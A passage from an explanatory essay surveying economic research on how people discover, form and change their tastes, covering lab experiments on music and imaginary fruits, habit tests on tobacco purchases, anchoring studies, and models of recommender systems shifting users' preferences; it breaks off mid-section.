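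For example, suppose a bus ride is worth 5 to Alice. She thinks there is a 40% chance that an Uber ride is worth 8 and a 60% chance that it is worth 2, so she expects 4.4. If she will never face the choice again, the bus is better. But suppose she has one more ride to make afterwards. If she takes the bus now, she learns nothing and takes it again, for a total of 10. If she tries Uber now, she gets 4.4 on average, then picks whichever she now knows is better. The second ride is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 on average, for a total of 10.6.

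Cooke's model has this form in general. Alice chooses a pair, consisting of what to consume now, c, and a menu A from which she will choose later. The value of the pair is

E[u(c)] + δ × E[the expected utility of the best option in A, once she knows u(c)]

where E is the average over the tastes she thinks she might have, and δ is how much weight she gives to the later period. The numbers above set δ to 1.

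In this model, Alice's willingness to commit to tomorrow's choice also depends on what she plans to do today. If she plans to take the bus today, she doesn't mind buying a pass beforehand that ties her to the bus tomorrow, since she won't learn anything that could change her mind. If she plans to try Uber today, she would rather leave tomorrow's choice open. With the numbers above, tying herself to the bus would leave her worse off by 6.2 − 5 = 1.2. If an analyst sees that she will pay to keep tomorrow's choice open when she is about to try Uber, but not when she is about to take the bus, he can infer that she is unsure how much she will like Uber.

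Learning can also spread from one good to another. By trying Lyft, Alice might learn something about how she would like its competitor, Uber. This makes it harder for the analyst to recover her beliefs from her choices. Cooke identifies them uniquely only by assuming that there is an option from which she learns at least as much as from any other. If the options include steak, chicken and lobster, a sampler platter with all three would be such an option.

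Cooke proves that, under his assumptions, reversals like Alice's partly reveal what she is unsure about. But he assumes that riding the bus today has no effect on how much she will enjoy it tomorrow, which rules out habit and a liking for variety. The analyst must also know which future choices she expected to have. Someone who had only her ride history, and hadn't heard the news about her job, could not tell whether she was experimenting or her tastes had changed.

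### Fifty rounds of music

A ride history or a listening log doesn't record how much the person enjoyed what she chose. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, recorded enjoyment as well as choices. In a Paris laboratory, 140 people, mostly university students, each made 50 choices among four styles of music. The 68 people in the familiar treatment chose among pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues, and the 72 in the unfamiliar treatment chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia.

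In each round, the participant picked a style, and the computer played her a one-minute sample from it. She had to listen to the whole minute through headphones, facing a blank screen, and then rate the experience from 1 to 10. The researchers used this rating to measure experienced utility. Everyone received 15 euros whatever they chose, so their incentive to choose well was that they had to listen to the style they picked. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers drew five random sets of ten rounds for each person and gave her a recording of the set she had rated highest.

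The total choices look like the result of stable tastes. In the familiar treatment, people chose pop/rock 40% of the time, rap 34%, classical 15% and jazz 11%. In the unfamiliar treatment, they chose Asian music 18% of the time and split the rest almost evenly among the other three styles. To see how choices changed over time, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues used a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of the four styles. It is 0.25 for someone who plays all four equally and 1 for someone who plays only one.

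| Rounds | Concentration, familiar | Concentration, unfamiliar | Mean rating, familiar | Mean rating, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 5.66 | 5.07 |
| 13–25 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 5.82 | 4.96 |
| 26–50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 5.47 | 4.72 |

In both treatments, people spread their choices at first, then narrowed them, and after round 25 the index hardly moved. Plott would expect this pattern. Someone choosing among the four styles at random would average about 0.31 over twelve rounds, because luck makes some styles come up more often than others. The index for the unfamiliar treatment was 0.29, so listeners spread their choices more evenly than random choice would, which suggests that many of them were deliberately trying all the styles.

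However, if people were finding out what they liked and choosing more of it, their ratings should have risen, but they fell in the second half of the session. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute this to satiation. In their model, a listener's enjoyment of a track is her taste for it plus a bonus of α/(1 + n), where n is the number of tracks she has heard in that style, including this one. They estimate α at 1.84 for familiar music and 0.82 for unfamiliar music. For a familiar style, the bonus therefore falls from 0.92 points on the first track to 0.17 on the tenth.

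This bonus never comes back after a break, so it describes novelty wearing off more than satiation, which is temporary. For individual styles, the effect was statistically significant only for pop/rock, rap, African and European music. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to style, since people are probably getting tired after rating music for most of an hour.

#### Estimating what the listeners were learning

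The researchers then fitted a model of learning to the choices. In the model, each listener updates her beliefs by the rule above, allows for the fading bonus, adds a random term to each style's expected value, and picks the style with the highest total. The random term makes her explore. When it is large, she picks almost at random, and when it is zero, she always picks the style she thinks best. In their best model, the term can shrink over the session and differ from person to person.

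The estimates differ between the treatments as one would expect if people were learning. The random term was 1.8 to 3.8 times larger for unfamiliar music, depending on the version of the model. It also faded faster, halving about every 13 rounds for unfamiliar music and every 19 for familiar music. Listeners who scored highest on the personality trait of openness explored more than those who scored lowest, by a factor of 3.4 for familiar music and five for unfamiliar music.

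The listeners also started out less sure of their tastes in unfamiliar music. About halfway through the first twelve rounds, a new track would have had a weight r of about 14% for African and Asian music and 8% for pop/rock. By the updating rule, a listener's starting belief about African music counted for roughly as much as one track, and her starting belief about pop for six or seven, so she was still learning about her taste in pop too.

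Lévy-Garboua and colleagues report that people went against their own best prediction 61.5% of the time with unfamiliar music and 44.7% of the time with familiar music. The predictions come from the fitted model, since nobody asked the listeners what they expected to enjoy. For comparison, a person choosing at random among four styles would go against the best prediction 75% of the time. (In the familiar treatment the model combined classical and jazz, so the figure for random choice among its three styles is 67%.)

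Lévy-Garboua and colleagues interpret these departures as rational, or nearly rational, exploration. That is plausible for the early rounds, but the rate of departures levelled off after about round 12 and stayed high, even though exploring has no point in the last few rounds of a session. The random term includes everything the model leaves out, such as boredom, passing moods and a wish for variety. The model's predictions for unfamiliar music are also not much better than guesses. Its reported fit implies that it typically gave the style a person chose a probability of about 27%, compared with 25% for a guess among four styles.

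The choice of styles may partly explain this. Before the experiment, independent judges sorted the tracks into the four categories. They agreed with the researchers on at least 88% of the tracks in each familiar style, but on only 53% to 61% in each unfamiliar one. A listener can't easily learn her taste for traditional American music if the tracks she samples are hard to distinguish from European ones.

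#### Classical and jazz

The results for classical music and jazz best support the idea of undiscovered tastes. At the start, these styles ranked lowest in the familiar treatment and pop/rock ranked highest. The listeners then enjoyed classical and jazz more than expected, and pop/rock less. The estimated average taste for classical and jazz together was 5.24, close to the 5.43 for pop/rock and above the figure for rap. An economist who looked only at the listeners' choices would have concluded that they liked classical and jazz much less than their ratings show.

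However, the study measured expected ratings indirectly. The researchers asked people how often they listened to each style, on a four-level scale, and converted the answers into expected ratings. Someone may rarely listen to jazz because her friends don't, or because she doesn't know where to begin, without expecting to dislike it. People may also have been disappointed with pop/rock because a computer picked the songs, whereas at home they play the ones they have already picked out as good.

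After 50 rounds, the estimated gap between people's predicted and actual enjoyment had shrunk for every style, though none had closed completely. It fell from 1.88 to 0.50 points for pop/rock and from 2.28 to 0.43 for African music.

In the familiar treatment, listeners who explored more early on gave higher ratings. Those who spread their first twelve choices most widely averaged 5.68 over the session, and the others averaged 5.43. In the unfamiliar treatment, both groups averaged 4.87. The early explorers in that treatment spent more time on Asian music, which most of them turned out not to like. The researchers conclude that exploration can also bring bad surprises that a listener has no time to make up for. But participants were not assigned to explore, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the unfamiliar treatment, the ratings of those who settled early averaged 5.58 in the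 first twelve rounds and fell to 4.64 afterwards. Perhaps they had settled because their first few tracks happened to be good.

People may also learn less well than Bayes' rule implies. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods compared several strategies with subjects' choices in laboratory bandit problems. Simple strategies best fitted the overwhelming majority of subjects. One was "win-stay lose-shift", in which a person tends to repeat a choice that went well and switch after one that went badly. The other was reinforcement learning, in which each good result makes a person more likely to choose the same option again. A listener who switches after any disappointing track would abandon good genres more often than the 6.7% in the example, although she would also return to them more readily.

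### Tastes that nobody discovers

The listener in the 6.7% example at least tried the genre. Delaney and colleagues start from the simpler point that people never try most things. One of them had avoided celeriac for years because she thought she wouldn't like it, but she liked it when she finally tried it. They ask which tastes a sensible person would leave undiscovered.

Delaney and colleagues assume that learning is as easy as possible. The consumer's tastes never change, she learns exactly how much she likes a good from one proper taste, and she never forgets. But a proper taste requires some minimum quantity, which they call a nibble. She can't learn whether she likes apples from a single atom of one. Having a nibble means going without something else, so even a perfectly rational consumer won't try everything.

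Trying a strange fruit, like the listener's trial of jazz, requires a sacrifice now and is worthwhile only if she will have enough later occasions to enjoy it. If she needs more than five occasions and the fruit is in the shops one week in four, she needs more than 20 weeks.

Most of the theory's predictions follow from this comparison. A consumer is less likely to discover her taste for a good if it is rare, expensive, available only in large quantities or unattractive at first sight, or if the alternatives look better. She is also less likely to discover it if she is poor, impatient or risk-averse, or has little time left. Being unsure about a good she has a low opinion of may tempt her to try it, since it could pleasantly surprise her, but being unsure about a good that looks attractive makes her less likely to try it.

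Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested many of these predictions with invented goods. They recruited 646 people online to play a game in which they bought food over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and was worth 65 points a unit. Ten imaginary fruits each appeared in either a quarter or half of the rounds. A fruit's true value was between 50 and 80 points and differed from player to player. At first the player saw only a rough guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in one version and 49 in another. Once she bought a unit, the software showed her the true value. She could buy three or six units a round, and earned a dollar for every 1,000 points.

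By the final round, only 15.9% of players with 10 rounds and 50.2% of those with 20 had tried all the goods. Lack of opportunity doesn't explain much of this, because players with 20 rounds had seen 98.5% of the goods on average. Leaving a bad fruit untried does no harm, but only 57.9% of players with 20 rounds had tried every fruit that was worth more to them than bread.

Players with more rounds or more to spend tried more of the fruits, as the theory predicts. They neglected fruits that appeared rarely or had low guesses. Contrary to the theory, players with 20 rounds tried fewer new fruits in the first round than players with 10, even though they had more reason to explore. Delaney and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

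#### Growing pessimism

The players' beliefs also became too pessimistic. For example, a player might guess that one fruit is worth 55 points when it is worth 75, and that another is worth 75 when it is worth 55. Her guesses are right on average. If the alternative is bread worth 65, she buys the overrated fruit and learns its true value, but doesn't buy the underrated one. Her average error across the two fruits is now −10 points, even though she is better informed.

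The same thing happened in the game. At the start, the players' average error was close to zero. By the end, it was −2.9 points for those with 10 rounds and −2.0 for those with 20. Players with 20 rounds guessed an average of 15 points too low in the last round for goods they still hadn't tried.

These players' choices nonetheless looked settled. About three quarters of those who played 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five. In round 20, players earned 95.4% of what they could have earned if they had known all their values, compared with about 91% in round 10 for those who played the shorter game. Delaney and colleagues take the remaining loss as evidence that undiscovered preferences can leave people worse off permanently.

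The experiment can't establish that conclusion. Players have no reason to try new things in the last few rounds of a finite game, so their stopping doesn't show that they would have stopped in a game without an end. Some of the loss also came from mistakes. In 21% of choices, players passed over an available option that they already knew was better. The argument for permanent loss depends mainly on the theory, in which the cost of a nibble can outweigh its benefits however long the consumer lives. The experiment also can't show that real tastes are fixed, because the researchers fixed the values themselves.

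Still, under this theory, Plott's advice to trust practised choices has a gap. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) argues that choices will eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at true preferences. Practice makes choices better evidence only about the options a person has experience with. If a diner has had the lentils and the lamb twenty times each and now always orders the lamb, that is good evidence that she prefers it to the lentils. But it isn't evidence of how much she would like the fish, which she has never ordered because she expects to dislike it.

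It also matters who decides what people try. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, point out that firms, digital platforms and policymakers often design the sequence of people's experiences. Unlike the diner, who could order the fish any evening, a listener rarely hears music that her app doesn't offer.

### When practice doesn't bring consistency

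Delaney and colleagues accept that people have coherent preferences but question whether people discover them. Other critics doubt that such preferences exist. Much of the evidence on whether they exist comes from choices between gambles, where economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The best-known violation is the Allais paradox. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of one million, and replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second pair. Someone who maximises expected utility would therefore choose the same way both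 times.

If Plott is right, such violations should fade with practice and feedback, and some do. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which repeating Allais-type choices reduced the violations only when subjects got feedback. Another well-known inconsistency is that people tend to demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Delaney and colleagues cite several studies in which repetition narrowed this gap.

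In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and his colleagues Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer ran their own tests of the hypothesis by giving people repeated experience of a task, with real money at stake and sometimes in a market. Sugden reports that violations of expected utility often persisted despite this practice.

Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed. They list a 2001 paper by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden among the experiments in which choices moved towards rationality with experience. Sugden cites the same paper as one in which violations often persisted. Both descriptions can be true if people improved but kept making some of the same mistakes. The disagreement would then be about how much improvement is enough to support the hypothesis.

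Defenders can reply that tastes for gambles are unusually hard to learn. Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) argue that people have difficulty learning their preferences for options with random outcomes. A person who played the first Allais gamble 50 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing the outcome that makes it frightening, in which she wins nothing. A music listener gets far more useful feedback, since every track she plays gives her some idea of how much she likes the genre. Defenders can therefore argue that failures with gambles are weak evidence about how people learn their tastes for songs or food.

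The reply is fair, but it leads to a difficulty that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised in a comment on Plott's paper. He complained that Plott assumed people's rationality to be "latent when it is not manifest in the behaviour of the moment". If economists treat every consistent choice as a discovered preference and every inconsistent one as a sign of too little practice, no choice can be evidence against their theory.

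Kahneman also objected that Plott's approach explained only the mistakes. He compared it to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, which shows that they use blur to judge distance in clear weather too. Similarly, whatever leads an inexperienced chooser to make mistakes may still affect an experienced one who chooses correctly.

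Ferreira and Gravel make the hypothesis testable by using the order in which a person makes her choices. They label each option according to whether she has chosen it before, and treat an untried option as different from the same option once she has tried it. Suppose a listener chooses between pop and jazz every month, and has tried neither. In January she plays pop, and in February and March she plays jazz. The January and February choices don't conflict, because she had tried neither genre before the first choice and only pop before the second. By March she had tried both, so if she goes back to pop in April, her March and April choices conflict in a way that discovery can't explain.

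This test makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but it assumes that people know how much they like something after trying it once. That may be reasonable for a brand of canned tuna. But tracks within a genre of music can differ greatly, so a listener who follows Bayes' rule perfectly may change her mind about the genre several times before her belief settles. The test would wrongly count some of those changes as evidence against the hypothesis. An economist could wait until the listener has more experience before applying the test, but would have to specify in advance how many tracks are enough.

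## The view that tastes themselves change

In the learning model that Lévy-Garboua and colleagues fitted to their music experiment, each track changes a listener's beliefs but not her tastes, apart from a fading bonus for novelty. Some things people consume must also change what they enjoy, as smoking does. A woman who has smoked for twenty years has little left to learn about how cigarettes make her feel, yet she craves one after breakfast. A woman who has never smoked doesn't, and no description of smoking, however accurate, would give her the craving.

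Samuelson's method infers one ranking from choices made on different dates, but even he had doubts about whether tastes stay fixed between them. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) quotes his 1952 remark that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect how he weighed wine against milk today. Economists have looked for such effects in tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and also in milk, coffee, cinema and religious practice.

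### A habit over two months

Habit formation means that past consumption changes the value of present consumption. In the simplest case it raises it. Suppose a listener has ten hours a month for music, and an hour of pop is always worth 6 to her. The value of an hour of jazz starts at 8 and falls by 1 for each hour of jazz she has already played that month. But each hour she played the month before adds 0.5. If she plays xₜ hours of jazz in month t, her gain over a month of nothing but pop is

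gain = (2 + 0.5xₜ₋₁)xₜ − 0.5xₜ²

She had never played jazz before January. If she thinks only about the current month, she plays jazz until another hour of it is worth no more than an hour of pop. In January she stops after 2 hours and gains 2. In February, January's listening has added 1 to the value of every hour of jazz, so she plays 3 hours and gains 4.5. She plays more because jazz is now worth more to her, not because she has new information or was wrong about jazz in January.

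If she plans ahead, she plays 4 hours of jazz each month. Her last two hours of jazz in January are worth less to her at the time than pop would have been, and she gains nothing that month. But in February she gains 8, so her total is 8 instead of 6.5. Someone who looked only at her January choices would overestimate how much she enjoyed jazz then.

The same example works for cigarettes instead of jazz, with one change: each unit smoked in January also reduces her gain in February by 3 through poorer health. If she ignores the future, she smokes 2 units and then 3, for a total gain of 0.5. If she plans ahead, she smokes nothing in January and 2 units in February, for a gain of 2. She smokes in February only because the example ends there, before any harm can follow. A habit can therefore make a person want more of something and also leave her worse off. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988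 theory of addiction applies this kind of planning to smokers.

### Consumption capital

Stigler and Becker had already argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that such examples don't require tastes to change. Tastes, they wrote, "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They proposed that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. The listener wants the appreciation of music, and an hour of jazz gives her more of it once she has trained her ear. Her accumulated skill, or consumption capital, grows as she listens, while her liking for appreciation stays the same.

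The jazz example fits this description with the same numbers. If we call last month's hours her jazz capital, the formula for her gain is the same in January and February, and only the capital differs. She still plays 2 hours in January and 3 in February, or 4 hours each month if she plans ahead.

Described this way, the theory is as testable as any other with a stable utility, because an economist has to explain a change in the listener's behaviour by her past listening, or by a change in prices or income. He can also predict that a listener who expects to give up music next month will play only 2 hours, because she has less reason to build up capital than one who expects to enjoy jazz for years. Since one utility covers both months, it also makes sense to say that the listener who plans ahead does better, with a utility of 8 rather than 6.5.

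Callahan (2001), in a commentary also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition. The objection is partly fair, because nobody can observe the capital apart from the choices it is supposed to explain. Still, the listener's latent taste for jazz has risen by February, whether we attribute the rise to her skill at listening or to a change in her preferences. The theory also leaves open who should decide which capital she builds up. A café that plays jazz all spring adds to her jazz capital without asking her, and a music app could do the same.

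### Crawford's test for habits

GARP compares bundles as if last quarter's cigarettes made no difference to this quarter's. Crawford's test adds last quarter's tobacco to each bundle. But nobody pays a separate price for tobacco they have already smoked, so he has to infer what it is worth to them. A packet bought today affects utility now and again next quarter, and for a buyer who plans ahead,

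price today = value of smoking it now + value of its effect next quarter

If a packet costs 5 and its later effect is worth −2 to her, she keeps buying until the last packet is worth only 7 to her now. The analyst sees the price of 5 but not the 7 and −2 that add up to it. Her purchases pass the test if some split of every price and some discount rate leave no contradictory cycle among the enlarged bundles. For any one discount rate the conditions are linear, so Crawford tries a series of rates and uses a computer to search for suitable values at each.

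He applied the test to a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. The sample consisted of couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was not in the labour force, and 2,388 of these households bought tobacco. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households.

He compared the habits model with GARP and with a life-cycle model in which households plan their spending over time but have no habits. He also calculated how often a household choosing at random would fail each test. The last column of the table gives Selten's measure of success.

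| Model | Households passing | Random choosers passing | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Life-cycle plan, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Adding a one-quarter habit raised the pass rate from 5% to 24%, but random choosers would have done just as well, so the increase is not strong support for habits. With a two-quarter habit, the pass rate was 91%, which is 11.5 points above chance. That is some evidence that past smoking matters, but it is much weaker than one would expect from the pass rate alone.

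Crawford also measured how close the households that failed the one-quarter test came to passing. Because the survey used national averages for prices and interest rates, he looked for the smallest changes to them that would let these households pass. For half of them, a change of about half a percentage point in the interest rate was enough. This makes the failures look less serious, but it also shows that small errors in the data can easily decide the result. Another limitation is that households kept spending diaries for only one week in each quarter. Crawford warns that averaging purchases over a period can make spending look smooth, which can be mistaken for habit.

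*I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) uses a model in which all past smoking adds to a single stock of addiction, instead of ceasing to matter after a quarter or two. This model had more predictive success on Spanish cigarette purchases than the short-memory version. But *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) shows that a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can't distinguish habit from anticipation, in which people get satisfaction now from what they expect to consume later. A household that passes the test for habit may therefore be anticipating future cigarettes instead.

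Tastes might also change because a person's life changes. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable between single people and couples, using household panels from three countries. The test clearly rejects stability in the Dutch panel. It does not reject stability for some periods in the Russian and Spanish panels, but in several of these cases prices had changed too little for the test to detect much.

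### The smallest change in taste that fits

Crawford allows tastes to change only through past consumption. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, allow them to change for any reason, but only for one good. A person's utility on occasion t is

v(x) + αᵗx₁

Here v is a base utility that never changes, x₁ is the quantity of good 1, and αᵗ is the extra value of each unit of good 1 on that occasion. A negative αᵗ means that she likes it less than she did at the start. Afriat's inequalities gain one term:

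vˢ ≤ vᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) − αᵗ(x₁ˢ − x₁ᵗ)

If every α is zero, these are the original inequalities, and the purchases must satisfy GARP.

Adams and colleagues prove that if a person buys a different amount of good 1 each time, some series of α's will fit any purchases. For example, a changing taste for cheese alone could explain everything a shopper buys for years. Asking whether taste change could explain her purchases is therefore pointless, so Adams and colleagues ask how much taste change is needed and look for the α's with the smallest sum of squares.

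The cheese buyer bought (1,4) at prices (1,2) and then (4,1) at prices (2,1). Using superscripts to label the trips, let λ¹ be 1 and α¹ be 0. The first purchase then requires v² to be at least 3 below v¹, and the second requires v¹ − v² to be at most 3α² − 3λ². Adams and colleagues also require α² to be at most λ² times the price of cheese, which was 2 on the second trip, so that cheese never has a negative value in the base utility. The smallest α² that meets these conditions is 2, with λ² equal to 1. Each unit of cheese is then worth 2 more to her than on the first trip. That equals the full price of cheese, so with her original tastes she would have bought four units only if cheese had been free.

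That is a large change in taste, but the same purchases could also mean that her tastes never changed and she had just learned that she liked cheese. If only a change in taste explains her purchases, the method gives the smallest change that would do so, and the actual change may have been larger.

Adams and colleagues applied it to tobacco in Britain from 1980 to 2000, when its price rose sharply relative to other everyday goods. They used a national spending survey and looked at people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided into those who left school at the minimum age and those who stayed on. To limit the influence of habit, they used data from only every second year. The survey interviewed different households each time, so they tracked light, moderate and heavy smokers, defined by their position in the distribution of tobacco spending. This works only if changes in taste don't reorder smokers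 within an education group, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Higher prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group without some loss of taste for tobacco. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated had lost significantly more of that taste than the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education levels was not significant, and those who also drank heavily had hardly changed how much they were willing to pay for tobacco, whatever their education.

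Over the same years, more people came to believe that smoking causes heart disease, and Adams and colleagues suggest that this information may have changed tastes. But a smoker who cuts down because she has learned of a risk may enjoy each cigarette as much as ever. Her beliefs about the product have changed, like those of the shopper who stops believing in fluoride. The researchers measured a fall in willingness to pay, and they can't tell from their data how much of it was taste change in the stricter sense.

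### Preferences made up on the spot

Smokers have a taste that can change, but a more radical view is that, for many goods, people have no settled preference until someone asks for one. They then construct it from whatever cues are available. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) provide the best-known evidence in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay for it, knowing that she might have to buy it.

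The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Still, nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, whatever their digits.

In another of their experiments, participants heard an unpleasant noise. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked how much each person would need to be paid to hear it for various lengths of time. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those first offered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Unfamiliarity with the noise can't explain the gap, because everyone had just heard a sample.

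If this is right, consistency is poor evidence of a discovered preference. A person may start from an arbitrary number and then make every later choice consistent with it. Her choices would become stable with practice, as Plott predicts, without reflecting any taste she had beforehand.

Later experiments have weakened the evidence. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects with common market goods and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original results also concern prices, and a student might know exactly how much she likes a wine but have no idea how many dollars that is worth.

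The same influence may affect ratings, which matters more for recommender systems. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, cite a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues, who found that showing people a system's own rating of a product influenced the ratings they gave. If an app displays "you'll give this 4.5 stars" before a song, the listener's rating no longer measures only how much she enjoyed it.

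### Models of recommendations that move tastes

The habits in Crawford's data came from goods that people chose for themselves. When an app picks the songs, it also influences which habits its users form. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's tastes by a list of numbers p, one for each attribute of the items, such as genre. Each item has a similar list q. They scale both lists to length 1, meaning that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. The user's affinity for an item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation her tastes become

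p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The step size η sets how easily recommendations change her tastes. They move towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, and they move further when her reaction is stronger. Dean and Morgenstern took this effect, called biased assimilation, from theoretical work on how opinions polarise.

Suppose a listener's tastes are 0.8 for pop and 0.6 for jazz, and η is 0.5. The app plays her one jazz track. Her taste for jazz rises to 0.9, and after rescaling her tastes are 0.66 for pop and 0.75 for jazz, so jazz is now her favourite. After five jazz tracks in a row, her taste for jazz is above 0.98. If she had started at −0.6 for jazz, the same five tracks would have taken her below −0.98, turning a mild dislike into an intense one.

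To maximise affinity in this model, an app only needs to find one item the user likes slightly and recommend it for ever. Dean and Morgenstern measure regret as the total gap between the user's affinity for each recommendation and the maximum of 1. For the listener who starts at 0.6, the gaps are 0.40, 0.25, 0.14 and so on, and their total levels off at about 0.92 however long she listens. By the usual standards this is an excellent recommender, but her high ratings at the end show only that it has been repetitive. It would have scored even better by playing only pop, and she would have ended up a pop fan.

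Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim instead to recommend things she likes without changing her tastes. With only pop and jazz, the app has to play the two genres equally often, even though she prefers pop. A pop track multiplies her pop number by 1.5 before rescaling, and a jazz track does the same to her jazz number, so one of each returns her tastes to where they started. If the app plays pop six times in ten, to match her preference, her taste for pop keeps growing. For larger catalogues, they give an algorithm that finds a suitable mix if the items are varied enough and the app knows her initial tastes. They also give conditions under which the app can work out those initial tastes from her reactions, even though each recommendation changes her tastes. Whether an app ought to keep tastes fixed is a separate, ethical question.

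The users in this model consume whatever the app recommends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let them refuse. A user has an opinion x between −1 and 1, which could also stand for a taste in films, and an innate opinion x₀ that never changes. The platform keeps recommending content with position u. After a click, her next opinion is

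αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

If she doesn't click, u drops out, and her next opinion is the average of x₀ and x, weighted by α and β. The model assumes that α is at least as large as β, so without clicks her opinion drifts back to where it began.

In the paper's example, a user strongly opposes some policy (x₀ = −1) and the platform keeps showing her articles in favour (u = 1). Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25. If she clicks on everything, her opinion moves to −0.5, then to −0.375, and approaches −1/3 but never passes it, because her innate opinion keeps pulling her back. If she then stops clicking, each step removes two thirds of the remaining drift, so her opinion is back to about −0.93 after two steps.

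A user who wants to keep a recommender from changing her opinion can click less and less over time, in which case she eventually leaves the platform and returns to her innate opinion. She can also cut back only when her opinion has drifted too far, which lets her keep some of her clicking while holding her long-run drift within a limit she has chosen.

She has to give up some enjoyment to do this. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh weight the average enjoyment she gets from clicking by λ, and subtract how far she ends up from her innate opinion, weighted by 1 − λ. If each click is worth 1, clicking on everything in the example is worth λ − (1 − λ) × 2/3 in the long run, and giving up clicking is worth 0. She is therefore better off giving up clicking if λ is below 0.4.

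*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds friends to the model, so the user also moves towards the opinions of people around her, who keep clicking. In this version, she clicks with some probability and reduces it each time she drifts past her limit. If the pull of the platform and her friends is strong enough, that probability falls to zero. But her friends still pass on some of what they have read, so she may never fully return to her innate opinion.

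Some of these models' assumptions have empirical support. Scoring items by p·q is standard in recommender systems and predicts ratings well. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which users report choosing strategically what to consume. These surveys support the assumption that people react to recommendations, but not the particular rule for cutting back. Davidson and Ye cite extensive empirical support for the social part of the model, in which people average their friends' opinions but stay attached to their own initial views.

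How strongly the platform influences tastes is much less certain. The values of η, α and β in the examples are invented, and both pairs of researchers take them as given in their theorems. Results can also depend on how the recommender works. Davidson and Ye describe an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues in which a simple recommender made a user's opinions more extreme. In Davidson and Ye's own simulations, adding viral content, which the system promotes because it is popular with other users, reduced polarisation. Measuring the platform's influence requires field evidence on real recommendations.

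The models also differ on what happens when the recommendations stop. Dean and Morgenstern's listener keeps her new taste for jazz indefinitely, because she has no innate taste to return to. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's user drifts back. They justify this with hedonic adaptation, the idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. An experimenter could test this by playing people a lot of jazz, then asking them to rate some before and after a month without it. If their tastes drift back, their ratings should fall. But the break would also let any satiation wear off, which would push their ratings up.

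## The view that clicks depart from what users want on reflection

The listener who meant to practise pop songs but let a jazz playlist run already knew how much she liked both genres, and her tastes didn't change that evening. If lapses like hers are common, clicks can be a poor guide to what a person wants, even when her tastes are stable and she knows them well. More experience of jazz wouldn't fix this, and neither would relying on her most recent plays.

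*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who finds that she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Online platforms are in the host's position, because they see what people consume but not whether they are glad of it. The paper also cites experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

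### Two systems in one user

In their model, two systems share control of a user who watches one item after another. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. Four numbers describe her situation:

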